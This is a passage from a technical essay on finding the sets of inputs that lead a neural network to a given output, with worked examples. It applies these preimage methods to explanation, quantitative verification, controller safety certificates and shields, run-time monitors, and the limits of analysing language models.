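The second column counts a feature even if it can vary only slightly, so 100% doesn't mean the region is large. When Labbaf and colleagues compared the regions directly, those from plain interpolation neither contained the interval regions nor lay inside them. Only interpolation that starts from the intervals is certain to produce a region at least as large as the interval region.

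The formulas are also much longer. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut the average number to between 4 and 26, depending on the interpolation algorithm, but took 7 to 17 seconds per example for the algorithms that had loosened the features. On a network for handwritten digits, even a less thorough reduction timed out for these algorithms, and the formulas had between 209 and 67,331 inequalities on average. Labbaf and colleagues measured length, running time and geometric extent. They call their explanations more meaningful than earlier ones, but did not test whether people understood them better.

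To make the result easier to read, they can also fix all but two features and look for a relation between those two. One such plot links a high predicted risk to increasing age and *decreasing* blood pressure. They present this as a relation that resembles the real world, although doctors usually regard high blood pressure as the risk factor. The proof shows only that the network behaves this way for a patient with the given values of the other eleven features. It is not evidence about patients, and a doctor might reasonably see the plot as a reason to distrust the network.

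### Which inputs, but not how

A program that tested whether x1 ≥ 0.5, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 or 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5 would have the same weakest precondition as our network, although it has no hidden units. We therefore can't tell from the set how a network reaches its decision. Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't tell from it which weights were responsible for the band either, so their program had to try the weights one after another.

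For many questions this doesn't matter. For example, whether a different x2 would have changed the decision depends only on the function the network computes, so the answer is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Methods that try to look inside the network also have problems, and Forets and Schilling note that researchers have shown many techniques for highlighting influential neurons or pixels to be misleading. But someone who wants to know whether the network uses a particular intermediate concept needs to look at more than the input set.

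Another objection is that people cannot interpret the set when the inputs are pixels. A person learns little from hundreds of polytopes like those *PREMAP* found for a small patch of an image, because each polytope is defined by inequalities on weighted sums of grey values. The set is still useful for measuring how often a decision occurs or for finding examples, but any explanation then comes from the examples.

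The set may also consist mostly of inputs that never occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur mention "fooling examples", which look like random noise to people but which networks classify with high confidence. If the domain is every possible image, the weakest precondition of "this is a 3" includes all the noise that the network classifies as a 3.

Unrealistic inputs affect explanations of single decisions too. At (0.3, 0.3), both features are needed only because x2 could otherwise fall below 0.2. If x2 is never below 0.2 in practice, x1 alone is enough. Choosing a domain that excludes the unrealistic inputs fixes this, and is easy for limits on age or speed. But for images, nobody has a short list of inequalities that separates photographs from noise.

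### Conditions on a hidden layer

Stating the precondition in terms of the values at a hidden layer partly answers these objections. It shows something about the internal process, and the conditions may be simpler because the earlier layers have already combined the pixels into features. In our small network, class 1's region is not convex in the inputs, but at the hidden layer it is defined by the single inequality h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 ≥ 1.

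Gopinath and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name "layer properties". A layer property specifies which units in one layer must be on or off, and it corresponds to a union of convex regions in the input space. It can therefore group inputs that look different but the network processes similarly. But on/off states alone can be too crude. In our network, the only on/off pattern that guarantees class 1 has units 1 and 2 on, and it covers 6% of class 1's region.

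*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool whose rules can also include thresholds on the units' values. The tool runs the network on a dataset, records the values at a chosen layer and trains a decision tree to predict the outcome from them. Every path to a leaf with only one outcome becomes a rule. The tool can then test the rules on new data or try to prove them with the verifier Marabou.

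A rule can pass every test and still not be a precondition. One rule for the digit 2 was right for all 917 training images that satisfied it, but its precision on new images was 94.66%. The proofs are also limited in scope. Marabou first checks only inputs and layer values within the ranges found in the training examples that satisfied the rule. If this fails, the tool narrows the layer values to those of a single example, and if that fails too, it narrows the input in the same way. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers just one input, so a successful run may prove the rule for only that input.

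Choosing the layer is difficult as well. The 2019 paper warned that a property too close to the output may cover every way of reaching the decision and so explain nothing. For example, a rule for the digit 5 in the 2025 paper consists of twelve thresholds on a final layer of ten neurons, apparently the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the others, so it does little more than restate the decision. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the network will choose 5, since the score for 9 may be as high as 2,664. Nevertheless, all the new images that satisfied the rule were fives that the network had classified correctly.

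*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) adapts interpolants to statistics. Its explanation is a condition on a hidden layer that links the input to the prediction with high probability, but without proof. The paper reports precise and understandable results but notes that some of its assumptions may be unjustified. Whether or not there is a proof, a person can understand a condition such as "unit 12 is on" only if they know what unit 12 responds to, which they have to find out separately.

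## Why does the question matter for systems in use?

Operators of a system with known faults need to know how common the faults are and which situations lead to them. They can learn both from the weakest precondition, which is the set of all inputs that lead to a given decision. An ordinary verification query ends once a single counterexample is found. For small controllers, approximations of this set can already show that a decision is right in most situations, or which states might lead to a collision some steps later. For language models, the set is easy to define, but known methods can describe only a tiny part of it.

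### What share of inputs satisfies a property?

A yes/no verifier returns "no" if even one input in the domain leads to the wrong output. *PREMAP* gives an example with Cartpole, a network that balances a pole on a cart. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to find that the network doesn't choose the required action for every input in the domain. In 3.6 seconds, *PREMAP* found two polytopes on which the network is guaranteed to choose it. They cover an estimated 94.9% of the weakest precondition, not of the domain, so the figure doesn't show how often the network is right.

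A quantitative property concerns the share of the domain. *PREMAP* writes it as (I, O, p), where I is a set of inputs, O is an output region and p is a proportion. With our domain X as I and our output region Y as O, the property holds when

vol(WPre(f, X, Y)) / vol(X) ≥ p.

For class 1 in our small network, the two boxes from earlier prove this for any p up to 43.75%, and the hull disproves it for any p above 78.2%.

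To check a property, *PREMAP* enlarges an under-approximation until it covers at least a fraction p of the domain's volume, and then answers "true". If every neuron is stable in every part of the domain, the approximation is exact, so the answer is "false" if its volume is still too small. If the program reaches its iteration limit first, it answers "unknown". On the small network, the three approximations we computed by dividing the square cover 28.1%, 41.7% and 51.0% of it. The third is enough to answer "true" for p = 50%. For p = 60%, the program could answer "false" only after continuing until every neuron was stable in every part. An over-approximation could sometimes refute a property sooner, but this procedure doesn't use one.

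*PREMAP* reports three tests with p = 90%:

| Network | Situation | Required decision | Share covered | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | own aircraft climbing, the other below it and descending | clear of conflict | 90.8% | 5.6 |
| Cartpole | cart right of centre and moving right, pole leaning right but swinging left | push left | 90.0% | 12.1 |
| Lunar lander | slightly left of the landing pad, moving right and descending fast | fire main engine | 90.0% | 429.5 |

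The remaining tenth may contain wrong decisions, correct ones that the approximation missed, or both.

The proof that a "true" answer is always correct assumes exact volumes, but the published algorithm estimates them. This matters most for the last two rows, where the share is right at the threshold. With 10,000 random samples, for instance, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Stopping as soon as the estimate passes the threshold also biases it upward. The polytopes don't overlap, so computing each volume exactly and adding them up would remove the doubt.

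Björklund and colleagues instead measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping. Their program draws many new sets of samples from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculates the volumes for each set. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. At every split, the program uses the same redrawn samples for both sides, because a larger share on one side means a smaller share on the other.

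### When some inputs are more common than others

A share of volume is a probability only if all parts of the domain are equally likely. In the small network, class 1 wins or ties on 7/8 of the quadrant of the square where both inputs are positive, but nowhere in the quadrant where both are negative. The table shows what happens if 90% of the inputs come from one of these quadrants and the rest are spread evenly over the other three.

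| Where most inputs lie | Lower limit from the two boxes | True probability of class 1 | Upper limit from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| spread evenly | 43.8% | 51.0% | 78.1% |
| both inputs positive | 70.8% | 82.6% | 97.1% |
| both inputs negative | 5.8% | 6.8% | 31.2% |

The boxes and the hull are the same in every row because whether an input leads to class 1 doesn't depend on how common it is. A new distribution changes only the probability of each part, so an operator can keep the proved sets and recalculate the probabilities when conditions change.

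Sometimes we know only roughly how the inputs are distributed, for example that no region is more than twice as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. In the VCAS test, the uncovered inputs make up 9.2% of the domain's volume, so under that assumption they would occur at most 18.4% of the time.

PREMAP2, the version by Björklund and colleagues, lets the user give each sample a weight. It then replaces the averages in its volume estimates with weighted averages. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable even when there are many samples. The program checks for this with the effective sample size,

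(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 1,000 samples of which ten have weight 1 and the others weight 0, this is 10.

Björklund and colleagues used weights from a statistical model of the population to test whether two small networks predict a high income equally often for women and men. Neither network received a person's sex as an input. The test allowed a difference of 0.15. The smaller network, with two hidden neurons, predicted a high income for 58.4% of women and 69.5% of men, which Björklund and colleagues count as within the limit. The larger network, with 15 hidden neurons, had average bounds of 51.1% to 53.2% for women and 66.9% to 68.5% for men. Björklund and colleagues conclude that it always violates the limit.

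These bounds don't support that conclusion, because the difference could be anywhere from 13.7 to 17.4 percentage points. If the limit instead means that the women's rate must be at least 85% of the men's, both networks violate it, because the ratio is about 0.80 (53.2/66.9) for the larger network and about 0.84 (58.4/69.5) for the smaller one. The estimates for the larger network are also uncertain, because the effective sample size was only 4% to 7% of the number of samples.

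### Which states lead to a collision?

A controller's decision changes the situation in which it makes the next one, so a harmless-looking choice may cause a collision several steps later. Backward reachability is the problem of finding all states that lead to a given set of states. Kotha and colleagues study a simple case in which an object moves along a line. Its state consists of a position q and a velocity v, and the controller π chooses an acceleration a = π(q, v). The next state is

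F(q, v) = (q + v + a/2, v + a).

Apart from the controller, F contains only affine operations, so F is also a network, and its output is a state. Kotha and colleagues write it as a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons.

Let T be the set of collision states and X the set of states that the system can occupy, and assume that the system never leaves X. The states that lead to a collision after exactly one step, two steps and so on are

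B1 = WPre(F, X, T), B2 = WPre(F, X, B1), B3 = WPre(F, X, B2), …

This follows from the rule for functions in sequence. The states that lead to a collision within k steps are those in T or in any of B1 to Bk.

For an example, let our small network control the position x1, with x2 fixed at −0.5. Class 1 then wins or ties when x1 ≥ 0.5. Suppose that class 1 moves the position 0.5 to the left, class 2 moves it 0.3 to the right, and an obstacle occupies positions 0.6 to 0.8. Leaving aside which endpoints belong to the intervals, we get:

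| Steps before the collision | Positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2, and 0.8 to 1 |
| 3 | −0.3 to −0.1, and 0.5 to 0.7 |

For the second row, we look for positions from which one move leads to the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. The system gets there by moving right from a position between 0 and 0.2, where class 2 wins, or left from a position between 0.8 and 1, where class 1 wins.

A state outside all these intervals and the obstacle is safe for three steps, but not necessarily for longer. From 0.25, for example, the system moves to 0.55, 0.05 and 0.35, then hits the obstacle at 0.65.

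If we can't compute the sets exactly, we need over-approximations, so that every state outside them is certain to be safe. Their errors can grow with each step. If we replaced the two intervals in the second row with a single interval from 0 to 1, the third row would become −0.3 to 1, which has length 1.3 instead of 0.4. In the comparison by Kotha and colleagues, ReBreach-LP became much looser in this way as the number of steps increased, while Invprop stayed close to the true set even ten steps back.

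In their drone example, Kotha and colleagues asked whether the drone could fly from a particular box of starting states into an obstacle. If the over-approximation of the states that lead to the obstacle at a given step doesn't overlap the starting box, no collision is possible at that step. A smaller over-approximation helps only if it removes an overlap, so the large reduction in volume they report doesn't by itself measure how many more safety questions the method can settle. The calculation used a linear model of the drone, so a proof would cover the real drone only as far as the model describes it accurately.

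### Guarantees without a time limit

Knowing that no collision occurs within ten steps tells us nothing about the eleventh. To cover all future steps, we need a set C of states that contains no collision and that the system never leaves:

C ⊆ WPre(F, X, C).

A system that starts in C is still in C after one step, and therefore after every later step. C is thus an invariant of the loop in which the controller acts repeatedly, like the invariants needed to find the weakest preconditions of programs with loops.

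In the example above, the only such set is the empty one. Every starting position leads to the range from 0 to 0.8. From there, the system cycles through eight positions that are 0.1 apart, and at least one of them is in the obstacle. If the obstacle instead occupies all positions above 0.8, then C = {x1 ≤ 0.8} works. Positions below 0.5 move to below 0.8, and positions from 0.5 to 0.8 move to the range from 0 to 0.3.

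Clement and colleagues train a second network V to describe such a set. C consists of the states s with V(s) ≤ 0, and a function h marks the safe states by h(s) ≤ 0. V is a valid safety certificate if every s with V(s) ≤ 0 also satisfies

h(s) ≤ 0 and V(F(s)) ≤ 0.

The violations form the set

{s in X : V(s) ≤ 0, and h(s) > 0 or V(F(s)) > 0}.

This is a weakest precondition for the network that computes V(s), h(s) and V(F(s)). The certificate is valid exactly when the set is empty.

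An earlier training method by Yang and colleagues searched for violations by following gradients, which can miss violations far from the search's starting points. When it missed some, the program started the slow formal verifier too early, the verifier found a violation, and training had to resume. This cycle sometimes repeated many times. The random-forest search described earlier is meant to prevent this by looking across the whole state space. If the verifier can't decide, training continues without a certificate.

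A valid certificate can also protect a system that uses a different controller. At each step, that controller proposes an action, and a program called a shield calculates the state it would lead to. If V is at most 0 there, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the action of a backup controller, the one whose certificate the verifier proved. Looking one step ahead is enough, because the certificate guarantees that the backup controller can keep the system safe when starting from any state in C. In our example with C = {x1 ≤ 0.8}, if another controller proposed a move from 0.6 to 0.9, the shield would reject it and let the small network move the position to 0.1 instead.

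The guarantee requires the system to start in C and the shield to predict the next state correctly. A stronger assumption concerns the backup controller. The verifier works with a neural network G that approximates F, and the proof assumes that the two agree exactly on all of C. A learned approximation rarely does. One could repair this by requiring a margin. If G(s) is never more than ε away from F(s), and V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, then

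V(G(s)) ≤ −Lε implies V(F(s)) ≤ 0.

For example, if L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the verifier would have to prove that V(G(s)) is at most −0.02. Someone would still have to establish the bound ε for the real system.

Clement and colleagues tested the shield on a small autonomous racing car, in a physics simulation and on a real track, and reported no violations of the safety constraints. This suggests the approximation was good enough under those conditions, but the tests can't replace the missing bound.

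### Accepting only inputs inside a proved set

A run-time monitor can check whether each input lies inside a stored under-approximation and let the system act only if it does. This is mainly useful when the measurements are uncertain, or when the stored set concerns later consequences that can't be seen from a single run of the network.

Suppose each measurement may be wrong by up to r. The true input then lies somewhere in a box around the measured input m. An inequality a·x ≥ b, where a·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, holds throughout this box exactly when

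a·m − r(|a1| + … + |an|) ≥ b.

In the small network, every input with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 leads to class 1. If each measurement may be off by up to 0.1, the measured values must add up to at least 0.7 for this inequality to guarantee class 1. Measured values of (0.3, 0.3) are not enough, because the true input could be (0.2, 0.2), where class 2 wins.

A monitor that checks one polytope at a time may reject more than necessary. We earlier divided the square at x1 = 0 and found separate polytopes on the two sides. The box around a measurement of (0, 0.9) lies partly on each side, so neither polytope contains all of it, even though every input in the box leads to class 1. The monitor can avoid this unnecessary rejection by cutting the box at x1 = 0 and checking each half separately.

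A monitor that relies on an approximation unavoidably rejects some inputs on which the network would have produced the desired output. At a coverage of 75%, it rejects a quarter of the volume of such inputs. The system therefore needs a safe fallback, such as handing over to a person or a backup controller, because without one the rejection is itself a failure.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

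A classifier assigns a class even to inputs unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is to train it with an additional output for unfamiliar inputs. In a test by Kotha and colleagues, the network had scores y0 and y1 for two classes and y2 for "unfamiliar", and it treated an input as familiar when max(y0, y1) ≥ y2. The weakest precondition of this output region contains every input that the network treats as familiar, including those nobody has tested.

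The network had two inputs, and the familiar training data formed two separate clusters. The set of accepted inputs was not convex, so a single convex over-approximation fitted it poorly.

| Method | Over-approximation's volume divided by the true volume | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming, undivided domain | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| Invprop, undivided domain | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| Invprop, domain divided into quarters | 1.14 | 12.0 |

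An over-approximation can only prove that the network rejects the inputs outside it. Björklund and colleagues added an under-approximation, which proves that the network accepts every input inside it. The over-approximation had a target ratio of 1.1 and took 2.9 seconds, and the under-approximation had 90% coverage and took 6.9 seconds. Together, they leave the network's verdict unproved only in a zone about a fifth as large as the accepted set.

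Björklund and colleagues call inputs outside the over-approximation "certified outliers", but they prove only that the network labels these inputs as outliers. To check whether the labels are correct, we have to compare the over-approximation with the data. If the network takes only two numbers as input, we can do this by looking at a plot. For photographs, we would need a separate description of which images count as familiar, and we train detectors because that description is hard to write.

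### Does the idea reach language models?

A language model takes a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, and replies have a maximum length, each prompt leads to exactly one reply. The weakest precondition of a kind of reply, such as one that contains a password, is the set of all prompts that lead to such a reply. This set is finite if prompts also have a maximum length, and the earlier rules for unions, intersections and complements apply to it.

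If the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, the same prompt can lead to many replies. We can then ask which prompts produce a given kind of reply with a probability of at least, say, 1%. The set of these prompts is again a weakest precondition, now for the function that maps each prompt to the probability of such a reply.

The difficulty is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens. A computer that tests 10,000 prompts per second could check them all in about three days and find the exact set. Checking all prompts of three tokens would take almost 400 years. There are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to list.

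Polytopes don't avoid this problem. The model turns each token into a vector, and a polytope could describe a region of vectors that lead to a certain output. But only 50,000 vectors at each position correspond to tokens, so the region's volume doesn't show how many prompts it contains. The exact methods for ReLU networks also don't apply to most language models, because most are transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values by one another and so aren't piecewise affine.

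Linear relaxations can still bound such operations. A single proof of the output for a region that allows five alternative tokens at each of 20 positions would cover 5^20 prompts, about 95 trillion. It could be useful for showing that synonyms don't change an answer, but it would cover only a fraction 10^−80 of all prompts of that length.

People search by hand or with a program for prompts that produce harmful replies, and they find these prompts one at a time. A single such prompt proves that the fault exists, but it doesn't show how large the full set is. If a search finds none, such prompts may still exist.

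Sampling can estimate how large the set is, but by the earlier formula for random tests, we would need to try about three billion prompts without seeing an output to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities in small transformers with less computation. Importance sampling concentrates on prompts that are likely to produce the output, then corrects for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's scores and extrapolates to rare outputs. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Both methods give estimates for a chosen distribution of prompts, but they do not guarantee limits on the probability or describe which inputs are in the set.

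*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always give different hidden states, the vectors that a transformer computes internally. "Almost always" means with probability one over the random weights at the start of training, and the proof shows that training preserves the property. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from its hidden states.

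Recovering one prompt is different from finding all prompts with the same output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20 prompts of 20 tokens but only 50,000 possible next tokens, so at least one token must be the output for 50,000^19 or more prompts. Each of these prompts has its own hidden states, and the algorithm needs those states to recover the prompt. We can describe which final hidden states would make the model choose a given token, but most vectors that fit this description don't come from any prompt. To find those that do, we would have to search the prompts again.

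Researchers have proved bounds on how often very small transformers give the right output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. These are quantitative properties, since they bound the share of inputs that lead to a correct answer. The injectivity theorem applies to much larger models but doesn't bound this share. The preimage methods described earlier achieved useful coverage on networks of up to 33,664 ReLU units, none of them transformers. No comparable guarantee appears to exist for a large language model with prompts of ordinary length.
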